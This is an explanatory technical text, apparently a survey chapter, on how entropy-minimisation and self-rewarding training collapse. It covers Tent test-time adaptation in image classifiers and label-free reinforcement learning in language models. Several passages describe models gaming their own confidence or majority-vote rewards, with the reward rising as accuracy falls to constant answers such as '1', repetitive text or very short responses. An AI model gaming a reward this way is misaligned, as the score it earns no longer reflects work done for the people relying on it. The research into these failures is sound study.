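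A class can also lead because it has more examples. In the shared-bias model, suppose 60 cats score +1.5 and 40 dogs score −1.5. Each photograph pushes equally hard at first, but the cats' combined push is 13.4 and the dogs' is 8.9, so b rises until the model labels everything "cat". With scores of +3 and −3, the same majority would raise b only to about 0.36, where each dog pushes enough harder than each cat to make up for there being fewer dogs. Unequal class frequencies are therefore most dangerous when the model is uncertain.

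Some classes keep their accuracy under a shift better than others that are equally common. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes this difference in transfer difficulty from class frequency. In its street-scene tests, self-training made results for riders and bicycles much worse, which widened the gap between classes. A class can be both common and easy to transfer, as the best-recognised classes often were in the street scenes of Chen and colleagues.

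Selecting only confident examples can increase an easy class's lead. *Dynamic Domain Adaptation for Efficient Inference* (2021) notes that the most confident samples may all come from a few easily transferred classes. In the shared-bias example, if every photograph trained on its pseudo-label, each cat would push b up by 0.182 and each dog would push it down by 0.378, which would favour the harder class. With an 80% confidence threshold, only the cats would qualify, so every update would push b up.

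### Skewed predictions on balanced data

A model can predict some classes more often than others even when all the classes are equally common in the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* with two systems that predate current work on test-time adaptation. One was CLIP, which they used to label 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without further training. The classes were about equally common, but CLIP assigned more than 3,500 photographs to one of them, about three times the true number.

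The other system was FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that takes confident pseudo-labels from lightly altered photographs and trains the model to give the same answers on heavily altered copies. The training data came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with four labelled examples per class. Although both the labelled and unlabelled data were balanced, the model's average predictions were highly uneven across classes, especially early in training, and the imbalance persisted.

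Wang and colleagues blame much of this bias on similarity between classes. They averaged CLIP's image features for each class and compared each average with its nine nearest neighbours. The ten classes that CLIP predicted least often usually had very similar neighbours, while the ten it predicted most often were more distinct. FixMatch also often labelled ships as planes. A model can assign many of one class's examples to a similar class, even if both classes are equally common.

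The classes that CLIP predicted most often tended to include more photographs that belonged to other classes. A stricter confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. When Wang and colleagues used FixMatch to train a model on CLIP's confident labels, accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.6% for CLIP alone. They interpret the drop as a sign that training amplified existing bias, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bias from that of other label errors.

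Ma and colleagues used entropy minimisation to adapt ViT-B/16 to noisy ImageNet photographs, with equal numbers in every class, then sorted the 1,000 classes by their share of the predictions. Balanced predictions would give each class about 0.1%, but the most-predicted classes had clearly larger shares.

However, accuracy can improve greatly even when the output is skewed. In their results for the same network and type of noise, entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 29.1% to 54.2%. But it reduced accuracy from 24.6% to 3.8% on photographs with artificial snow, and from 30.2% to 9.6% on those with frost. The skew is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that adaptation has already done more harm than good.

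Kang and Guo more recently tested seven vision-language models on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, counting a run as collapsed when more than half the predictions went to one class. Tent collapsed on at least one type of corruption for six of the seven models. In the collapsed runs, the most-predicted class received an average of 61% to 96% of predictions, depending on the model, although each class made up 10% of the photographs.

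Tent's effect also depended on the type of corruption. For CLIP, it raised average accuracy on weather corruptions from 76.5% to 84.8% but cut it on noise from 44.7% to 24.0%. Noise also compressed the features most.

### Predicted too often or too confidently

A model can predict a class too often, or predict it the right number of times but with too much confidence. The table compares two imaginary models on 50 cats and 50 dogs, and gives the total push of each predicted class under entropy minimisation.

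| Model | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Average probability of "cat" | Push towards "cat" | Push towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "cat" too often | 70, at 60% confidence | 30, at 60% confidence | 54% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Overconfident about "cat" | 50, at 99% confidence | 50, at 70% confidence | 64.5% | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Only the first model has an imbalance in its top predictions. The second predicts the correct number of cats, but its average probabilities are more skewed than the first model's. The pushes on a shared bias increase the excess of "cat" predictions in the first model, but move the bias towards "dog" in the second, where the confident "cat" predictions have little influence.

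The choice of measure therefore affects which problem a remedy corrects. Reweighting by predicted class changes the influence of the 70 "cat" predictions in the first model but does nothing in the second, where the counts are already equal. A balance term based on marginal entropy acts more strongly on the second model because it uses average probabilities. Chen and colleagues treated the two problems separately, using the maximum squares loss for confident pixels and predicted class counts within each image to limit the influence of classes that covered many pixels.

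## How adaptation first helps and then collapses

Most of the evidence about long runs of entropy minimisation comes from Tent, which adapts a model to each batch of inputs as it arrives. Tent often improves accuracy within a few hundred updates, but in longer runs the gains can shrink and accuracy can then fall far below that of the unadapted model.

### One step of Tent

Tent works through a network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals passing between other layers in a standard range. For each channel, one of the many features that a layer computes, a normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

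output = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

A network normally keeps all four numbers fixed after training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, change them as follows:

1. A batch of, say, 64 photographs arrives. Each normalisation layer discards the mean and standard deviation from training and calculates new ones from the batch.
2. The network predicts a class for every photograph, and the user receives these predictions.
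3. Tent averages the entropy of the predictions and calculates its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. It moves each γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay as they were.

The update comes after the predictions, so it affects only the next batch. Wang and colleagues also tried updating other parts of the network. Updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer raised accuracy at first but then lowered it.

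"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" argues that optimising a whole batch through shared parameters prevents the trivial solution. Sharing parameters makes it harder to sharpen each prediction separately, but the model can still minimise entropy by confidently predicting the same class for every input.

The early results were good. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, Tent had an average error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for calculating new means and standard deviations without the entropy step. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the new statistics alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it further to 14.3%. Most of that improvement therefore came from the new statistics. This matters in a long run because the network recalculates its statistics for each batch, while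 the entropy step's changes to γ and β accumulate.

Tent also failed in an early test, when Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers and the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. When they adapted a network from house numbers to handwritten digits, the error fell from 18.2% to 8.2% after ten passes through the data and to 6.5% after 100, so adapting for longer isn't always harmful. The ImageNet-C tests could not show the effect of a long run on that dataset, because they restarted from the original model for each type and severity of corruption, and each run lasted for 50,000 photographs, or about 780 updates.

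### A model that improves and then fails

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced both outcomes in a model with only two adjustable numbers. The data were points on a plane, half from each of two Gaussian clouds. The model normalised the two coordinates and drew a straight decision boundary through the centre. After training it on clean data, they rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the line joining them. Tent could then adjust only the two coordinate scales, which let it turn the boundary but not shift it.

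With a noise variance of 4 in the main noisy direction, the boundary turned to a position with high accuracy and stayed there. With a variance of 25, accuracy also rose at first, but the boundary kept turning and accuracy then fell. Entropy fell throughout.

Strong noise scatters the points widely, and the model makes confident predictions for points far from the boundary. It can therefore lower its entropy by classifying points by their position along the noisy direction, even though that position is only weakly related to their class. The boundary happened to pass through a position that separated the classes well on its way to this solution.

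This failure does not involve easy-class bias. The data are symmetrical and the boundary always passes through the centre, so the model assigns half the points to each class throughout. Marginal entropy therefore stays at its maximum while accuracy falls.

### Seven and a half million photographs

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions to see what happens in real networks. Each photograph has two corruptions, and across successive photographs one fades as the other grows stronger, as when fog gives way to rain. They created three levels of difficulty by adjusting the mixture so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would have a steady accuracy of about 34%, 17% or 2%. Each level has nine runs, and each run contains 7.5 million photographs, or about 117,000 updates. The table gives average accuracy over whole runs. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

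| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Soft likelihood ratio | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

The second row shows that the new statistics did no lasting damage. Tent, which adds only entropy updates to the same statistics, ended up far below the unadapted model. Mummadi and colleagues designed the soft likelihood ratio loss to keep updating the model on confident examples. Here it was combined with a balance term and a frozen last layer and still did poorly, which suggests that fixing reward collapse is not enough to prevent failure over a long run.

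ETA minimises entropy only on examples that are fairly confident and unlike earlier ones. On an older benchmark, which runs through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence and is a tenth as long as the newer one, it averaged 43.8% accuracy against 18.0% for the unadapted model and showed no sign of collapse. In separate tests on single corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after only about 12,500 photographs, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. EATA, which adds a penalty for changing important parameters, was the only one of the seven published adaptation methods to stay ahead of the unadapted model. With a transformer in place of ResNet-50, even EATA fell behind on the medium level, at 38.5% against 42.0%.

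Press and colleagues call a model collapsed once its accuracy drops below that of the unadapted model. This definition covers more than constant-answer collapse, since a model can become less accurate while still predicting many classes.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the benchmark with newer methods. Two of them, CMF and REM, did well on the easy and medium levels but eventually collapsed on the hard one. ETA again averaged close to zero on the hard level but scored 19.0% on the medium level, compared with 1.1% in the original test. The medium result varied widely between runs. Averages over such long runs depend heavily on when collapse begins, which may explain part of the gap.

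Some long runs do not collapse. Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, and it remained stable. Having only ten classes does not guarantee stability, though. Kang and Guo saw vision-language models collapse on the same kind of photographs.

Ma and colleagues found another exception with ViT-B/16. When Tent adapted the network to the 15 corruptions in sequence, it beat the unadapted model on every one. Accuracy on snow, the eighth corruption, was 55.7%, compared with 3.8% when Tent adapted the network to snow from the start. The earlier corruptions may have moved the network to a better starting point, in which case the order of new conditions can determine whether adaptation works.

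### Tighter clusters, then drift

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues looked inside the network for the point where adaptation stops helping. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates, using three collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They then used an algorithm to sort the features of images from 16 broad classes into 16 clusters, without using labels.

They took two measurements. The first, the silhouette score, is high when images lie close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. The second, which they call shift distance, is the average distance between each cluster and the average features of one class of clean photographs, with clusters and classes paired to make the result as small as possible. It grows when the adapted features move away from where the network learned to recognise each class.

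Accuracy rose in the first phase and fell in the second, but the silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both. In the first phase, the shift distance changed little, and the increase in silhouette score correlated with the gain in accuracy at 0.70. In the second, the shift distance grew, and its increase correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.79.

Tight clusters make predictions confident wherever the clusters lie, so entropy can keep falling through both phases. But the classifier's last layer stays fixed, so it gives the right answers only if the clusters remain in roughly the right places, which entropy doesn't measure. Measuring the shift distance requires clean photographs with known classes, which a model in use usually doesn't have.

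Another of their experiments suggests that misclassified photographs can help to organise the network's features. This challenges the usual explanation for the early gains, which is that most of the answers being sharpened are correct. They adapted the network to moderately noisy photographs after removing the roughly 45% that it had originally classified correctly. Accuracy on separate photographs still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the photographs. Even when they removed every photograph whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

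This result does not hold under harsher conditions. *ZeroSiam* (Chen et al.) reports a similar test with the most severe corruptions, five other networks and one photograph per update. Tent raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 33.2% when it adapted to all the photographs, but lowered it to 21.7% when it adapted only to those the original model had misclassified. Wrong answers may do little harm when the features are still fairly well organised and much more when they aren't.

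### What speeds up the collapse

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested Tent under three conditions common outside the laboratory: inputs that arrive one at a time, inputs sorted by class, and streams that mix several corruptions. They also compared three types of normalisation. Batch normalisation, which the original Tent experiments used, calculates statistics across all the images in a batch, while group and layer normalisation calculate them separately for each image. The table shows average accuracy before and after adaptation at the highest corruption severity.

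| Condition | ResNet-50, batch normalisation | ResNet-50, group normalisation | ViT-Base, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 18.0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 21.5% | 29.9% → 47.7% |
| Sorted by class | 18.0% → 2.1% | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0% → 2.3% | 30.6% → 13.4% | 29.9% → 16.5% |

Each condition distorts the batch normalisation statistics differently. A single image gives a poor estimate of the mean and standard deviation. In a mixed stream, the estimate averages over fog, blur and noise and fits none of them well. If every photograph in a batch shows a dog, subtracting the batch mean removes some of the features that identify dogs.

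Sorting the data by class also affects the entropy updates, whatever the type of normalisation. In a batch of dog images, most examples push a shared bias in the same direction, so it can move far before the next class appears.

Normalising each image separately avoids the faulty statistics but doesn't remove the trivial solution. The group-normalised ResNet-50 became less accurate under severe noise even with shuffled batches of ordinary size, while the batch-normalised version improved. The difference may arise because batch normalisation subtracts any shift shared by all the images, which works against a drift of the whole batch towards one class. ViT-Base also had some failures that its averages don't show. On the class-sorted stream, its accuracy rose from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog but fell from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost.

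The severity of the corruption matters as much as the order of the data. When Niu and colleagues mixed corruptions of medium severity, Tent raised the accuracy of ViT-Base from 53.8% to 70.2%, but on the severe mixture the model lost nearly half its accuracy. The mixed stream was 15 times as long as a test on a single corruption, so some of the damage may have come from the extra updates rather than the mixing.

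Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in more recent networks when they ran Tent on the severe mixture with three small image classifiers. Accuracy fell from 34.7% to 27.8% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, from 31.3% to 6.7% for Swin-Tiny and from 22.9% to 7.1% for ViT-Small. Accuracy can also decline slowly. On shuffled photographs with one corruption at a time, ViT-Base rose from 29.9% to 47.9% in its first pass through the data, then fell to 45.5% in the third pass and 41.3% in the fifth.

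Niu and colleagues also recorded the gradients of the group-normalised ResNet-50 as it collapsed. The gradients jumped in size, then fell almost to zero as the model began to assign every image to one class. At medium severity the model did not collapse, and its gradients stayed within a steady range. They concluded that a few noisy examples with large gradients destabilise the model, so their method, SAR, filters out high-entropy examples.

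The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the drift caused the large gradients, as Nielen and colleagues later concluded from their own experiments. Niu and colleagues tried capping the gradients. A tight cap prevented collapse but left accuracy only slightly above that of the unadapted model, and a looser cap did not prevent collapse. Since a tight cap slows all learning, this result doesn't show whether the noisy examples caused the collapse. The later fall to zero is reward collapse, since almost every prediction has become certain.

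### Two ways to lower entropy without learning

Chen and colleagues describe two shortcuts that Tent takes: inflating the logits and aligning them towards one dominant class. The table applies each shortcut, and a real improvement that corrects the one mistake, to four imaginary photographs. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Dominance, a simple version of Chen and colleagues' measure, is the absolute value of the average score divided by the average of the scores' absolute values. It reaches 1 when all the scores have the same sign, and so give the same class.

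| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Prediction entropy | Dominance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 3 of 4 |
| Real improvement | +3 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| All scores doubled | +4 | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 3 of 4 |
| All scores multiplied by 5 | +10 | +5 | −5 | +2.5 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 added to every score | +7 | +6 | +4 | +5.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

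Multiplying the scores by five cuts the entropy from 0.55 to 0.09 but changes no predictions, so Dog 2 is still misclassified. Adding five to every score lowers the entropy further and makes every prediction "cat". Both shortcuts give a lower loss than the real improvement does.

Exact scaling does not affect accuracy, but in a real network an update that enlarges the logits of one photograph can change the predictions for others. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models only to increase the size of their logits, and accuracy fell to zero in every model.

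Logits can grow during test-time adaptation even when the last layer stays fixed, because larger scales in earlier normalisation layers can enlarge the features that reach it. In *The Entropy Enigma*, however, Press and colleagues had suggested that growing logits are not the problem in most test-time adaptation, because the last layer is fixed. When Tent adapted a group-normalised ResNet-50 to snow, Chen and colleagues measured a rapid increase in logit size, along with rising dominance and falling accuracy. They ran Tent at the same learning rate as ZeroSiam, their own remedy, although the usual rates for the two methods differ tenfold on this network. The speed of the failure may partly reflect that choice.

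### Why entropy is a poor alarm

Entropy falls in both successful and failing runs, so a falling value shows that the optimiser is working but not whether accuracy is rising. In the two-cloud example, entropy keeps falling smoothly as accuracy peaks and then declines, so it doesn't indicate when adaptation should stop.

Extremely low entropy is more informative, since on difficult photographs it often means that a model has already collapsed. SAR therefore restores the original parameters when a running average of the entropy drops below a small threshold. For ViT-Base on the class-sorted stream, this reset raised accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%. It did not help the group-normalised ResNet-50, whose accuracy on snow fell from 40.4% before adaptation to 23.5% without the reset and 22.5% with it.

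Parameter size is no better as a warning. In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues found that the scales and shifts of a ResNet-50 grew throughout the network during a long run, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed.

A sudden rise in the share of predictions going to one class is earlier evidence that the model is drifting towards the constant answer. It can be a false alarm, because a stream sorted by class contains long runs of one class. No such rise occurs in a failure like the one in the two-cloud example, where the model predicts both classes equally often but gets many points wrong.

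Changes in individual predictions are a better guide to accuracy than confidence is. Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 for 1,000 updates and counted how many of 1,000 photographs changed class, giving more weight to those that the model had first classified confidently. They used this count to estimate the original model's accuracy on 23 datasets, with an average error of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 26 points when they used the model's average confidence as the estimate. The count measures how well the model suited the data before adaptation, so it can be used to identify a risky run but not the update at which accuracy begins to fall. They also needed labelled photographs from other datasets to convert the count into an accuracy estimate.

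## How language models that reward themselves converge on one answer

Language models can also train on their own confidence, and after long training they can end up giving the same answer to every question. Unlike an image classifier, a language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a separate softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token. A solution to a mathematics problem may be hundreds of tokens long, and only the last few contain the answer. The model can therefore be uncertain about its wording, its answer or both.

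### Rewards without reference answers

Reinforcement learning normally trains a reasoning model on problems with known answers. The model writes several responses to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. Label-free reinforcement learning keeps this procedure but computes the reward from the model's own output.

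One such reward is low token entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, give a response of T tokens the reward:

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability distribution from which the model drew token t. Agarwal and colleagues used the same reward and a variant based on the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Tent changes the parameters along the gradient of the entropy itself, whereas with this reward the entropy only scores whole responses, and the update makes the more confident ones more likely.

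The other common reward is agreement with the majority. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 responses to a problem and a program extracts the final answers. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training uses 32 of the responses, each with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. If the correct answer is in the minority, training makes it rarer.

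Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in these pseudo-labels. The first is that a small sample may miss the model's most frequent answer, which more responses would fix. The second is that the most frequent answer may be wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, extra responses only make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying this second error generally requires outside supervision.

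### Uncertainty about tokens and about answers

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution and is certain of every token except the one that gives the answer, which is equally likely to be 3 or 8. The average token entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.003, which looks like near-certainty. The entropy of the final answer is 0.69, the maximum for two answers.

Token entropy can also be above zero when answer entropy is zero. For example, a model may choose at random between an algebraic and a geometric method that both lead to 12. The random choice raises token entropy where the methods diverge, but the final answer is always the same. A majority-vote reward doesn't affect this variety, because it depends only on the final answers. A token-entropy reward favours whichever method the model writes with more confidence.

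The expected token entropies of a response add up to the entropy of the whole response, and the answer's entropy can't exceed that total, since the response determines the answer. A model that is certain of every token is therefore also certain of the answer. But the reward uses the average entropy per token rather than the total. If the model adds 200 predictable tokens to the solution above, the average halves, while the two possible answers remain equally likely.

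*EMPO*, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), works between the two levels. It groups responses by meaning and lowers the entropy over the groups, so different wordings of the same answer count together.

All these rewards treat each problem separately, and none includes the marginal entropy across problems. A model that always answers "1" has zero answer entropy on each problem and receives the full majority-vote reward, just as the constant classifier has zero loss on the four photographs of cats and dogs.

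### Early gains

The table shows early results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school competition. Qwen, Llama and Mistral are families of models with downloadable weights. The models trained on the same 30 problems they were tested on, but without the answers.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority answer | 12.9% | 40.2% |
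| Qwen3-8B | Majority answer | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Majority answer | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | Majority answer | 0.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low token entropy | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Low token entropy | 14.3% | 16.7% |

The majority-vote results come from Zuo and colleagues, and the token-entropy results from Prabhudesai and colleagues. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its accuracy also rose on the others.

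Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. These benchmarks require the final answer in a marked box, and a model can lose points by putting it elsewhere. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and compared its average accuracy on five benchmarks. Accuracy was 50.2% before training. A reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 52.8%, as did a reward assigned by coin toss. Majority voting raised it to 55.9% and low token entropy to 57.7%. The coin-toss reward, which carried no information about the answers, therefore produced about a third of the gain from low token entropy. The lead of low token entropy over majority voting came entirely from AIME, and the two were level on the other four benchmarks taken together.

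*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that performance improved meaningfully within ten training steps, but that lowering the entropy past a certain point can damage reasoning.

### Longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. They measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems and trained a second model using the true answers for comparison.

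At first the two models improved at about the same rate. The self-rewarding model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its original level and three quarters of the other model's final accuracy. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped. After 1,200 steps it answered "1" to every problem, alongside unrelated fragments such as "espionage" and "MemoryStream". Each step used 16 problems, so the first 600 steps covered 9,600, and the decline began before the model had seen the whole collection once.

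The collapsed model chose its tokens almost at random but put all its probability on one answer. A token-entropy reward would have penalised this near-random text, but it would not have ruled out fluent responses that always ended in "1".

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model reasoning correctly but reporting the wrong answer. By step 846, training on science problems with majority-vote rewards had taught Qwen2.5-3B to answer "0" to unrelated questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then put 0 in the answer box.

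How soon a model fails varies with the data. On MATH, an easier collection of 12,000 problems, Shafayat and colleagues found that self-training performed as well as training with true answers and collapsed only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was similarly stable on MATH but not on DAPO. *Co-rewarding* (2025), however, reports sharp declines on MATH for three other Qwen models.

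He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. All five runs improved and then declined, but in different ways:

- Both token-based entropy rewards led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the average entropy per token.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because that probability is a product of token probabilities and every extra token reduces it.
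- Majority voting declined more slowly, as did self-certainty, which rewards token distributions that are far from uniform.

They then combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Training on verified answers can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces, as Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*. That is a separate phenomenon, because the reward still depends on the answer being correct.

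### Why one problem at a time is not enough

He et al. explain the decline as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever answer the model already prefers. In their idealised version of majority voting, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor were two, that answer's probability would rise from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real updates raise the probability more slowly, but they raise it whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

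To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right, or right to wrong, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

Sharpening of this kind can't make a model give the same answer to every problem, though, so something else must pull its answers together. If the answers to each problem only moved towards their initial majority, the model would end up confident and about as accurate as its original majority vote. It would still give different answers to different problems, such as 12 to one and 68.4 to another.

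Collapse seems to depend on the number of training problems. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems were stable, while runs on 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Heavy repetition can't be the cause, because each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

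Wrong pseudo-labels can't be the whole cause either. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model grew confident in those wrong answers, yet it didn't collapse, and its accuracy on two separate competitions improved. Press and colleagues similarly found that an image classifier improved while adapting only to photographs it had misclassified.

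Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set is safe because the model's responses to each problem soon agree, after which the reward no longer distinguishes one response from another and learning stops. This is the counterpart of reward collapse. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the responses still differ. Small sets also cause only local changes, according to He and colleagues, whose measure of distance from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These explanations fit the stable runs, but they don't explain why the threshold lies at a particular number of problems.

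### The push from three responses

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives a threshold from a simple model in which every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. For one problem, let z be the logit of plus and p its probability. The model samples three answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. A rewarded plus pushes z up by 1 − p, and a rewarded minus pushes it down by p. The update averages over the three samples, so there are four cases:

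| Answers | Probability | Push on z |
|---|---|---|
| Three plus | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two plus, one minus | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One plus, two minus | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three minus | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiplying each push by its probability and adding gives the average. The two middle rows cancel, which leaves p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³, or:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push from majority voting is zero at an even split, positive when plus is more likely and negative when minus is. It peaks at 0.096 when the probability of plus is about 0.79, then falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. With two classes, the push from entropy minimisation, z·p(1 − p), has almost the same shape and peaks at a probability of 0.82. Majority voting therefore also produces a form of reward collapse, even though it doesn't involve computing entropy.

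### When a shared push grows

Problems, like photographs, affect each other through the model's shared parameters. Ding represents this by giving problem i the logit:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Each problem has its own number uᵢ, while all problems share the direction v, which moves them towards the same answer. The coupling λ sets how strongly v moves each logit. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a certain number or format.

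Suppose half the problems have a logit of +0.5 and half have a logit of −0.5, so their pushes on v cancel. If v then shifts slightly by chance and every logit rises by 0.1, the problems at +0.6 each push v up by 0.067, while those at −0.4 each push it down by 0.047. The upward push is now stronger, so v rises further and the imbalance grows. If the logits had started at +2 and −2, the same shift would have produced an upward push of 0.076 and a downward push of 0.084 per problem, and v would have moved back towards zero.

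The peak of F marks where a small shared push stops growing and starts to shrink. The push grows as long as p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 (logits between −1.32 and +1.32) and shrinks outside that range. The cats and dogs case with one shared bias behaved the same way, with a logit limit of 1.54 instead of 1.32.

### A race that depends on the number of problems

Each problem also sharpens on its own, which carries it out of the unstable range. Collapse depends on whether the shared direction grows enough before that happens. If a is the distance of each logit from zero, w the shared shift, N the number of problems and η the step size, the two rates are:

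rate of sharpening = (η/N)·F(a)

rate of shared growth = ηλ²·F′(a)·w

Here F′ is the slope of F with respect to the logit. Doubling the number of problems halves how often each one comes up, so each takes twice as many steps to sharpen. But every problem in every batch pushes v, so v keeps growing at the same rate and has more time to grow before the problems sharpen.

Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation. Adding up the growth from the starting logit to the edge of the unstable range gives the logarithm of the total amplification:

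Λ = λ²N·ln[F*/F(a)]

F* is the maximum push, 0.0962. With a starting logit of 0.5, p is 0.622 and F(a) is 0.0576, so the logarithm of F*/F(a) is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, λ² is 0.01 and Λ is 0.00514 times the number of problems. For 128 problems, a shared disturbance roughly doubles before the problems sharpen. For 2,048 problems, the formula gives a factor of about 37,000, far more than enough to overturn every problem on the losing side.

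In simulations with random sampling, Ding found that runs began to collapse when Λ reached about 2.6. The critical number of problems is then 2.6/0.00514, or about 506, compared with 536 in the simulations with these settings. Above the threshold, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the constant of 2.6 was fitted to the simulations. A better test is whether one constant works for other settings. Ding varied the coupling and the starting confidence over twelve sweeps. The critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740, while the fitted constants stayed between 2.1 and 3.6.

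When all problems had starting logits of 1.4 or more, outside the unstable range, the model kept its answer to every problem in every run, even with 16,384 problems or ten times the usual training. But when the model was uncertain about 30% of the problems and confident about the rest, it collapsed at about 14,700 problems.

The critical number also depends on the training method. With GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response relative to the others in its group, it rose from 548 with three samples per problem to 1,557 with 16. With the Adam optimiser, it was about nine times as high as with plain gradient steps at the same coupling. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, and with more than three samples, so the figure of 506 doesn't apply to those models directly.

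### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding then tested the mechanism in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks were right 82% to 92% of the time. Ding then trained them on majority-vote rewards alone.

In the ordinary version, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. One network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Making the initial answers less certain also increased the number of collapses.

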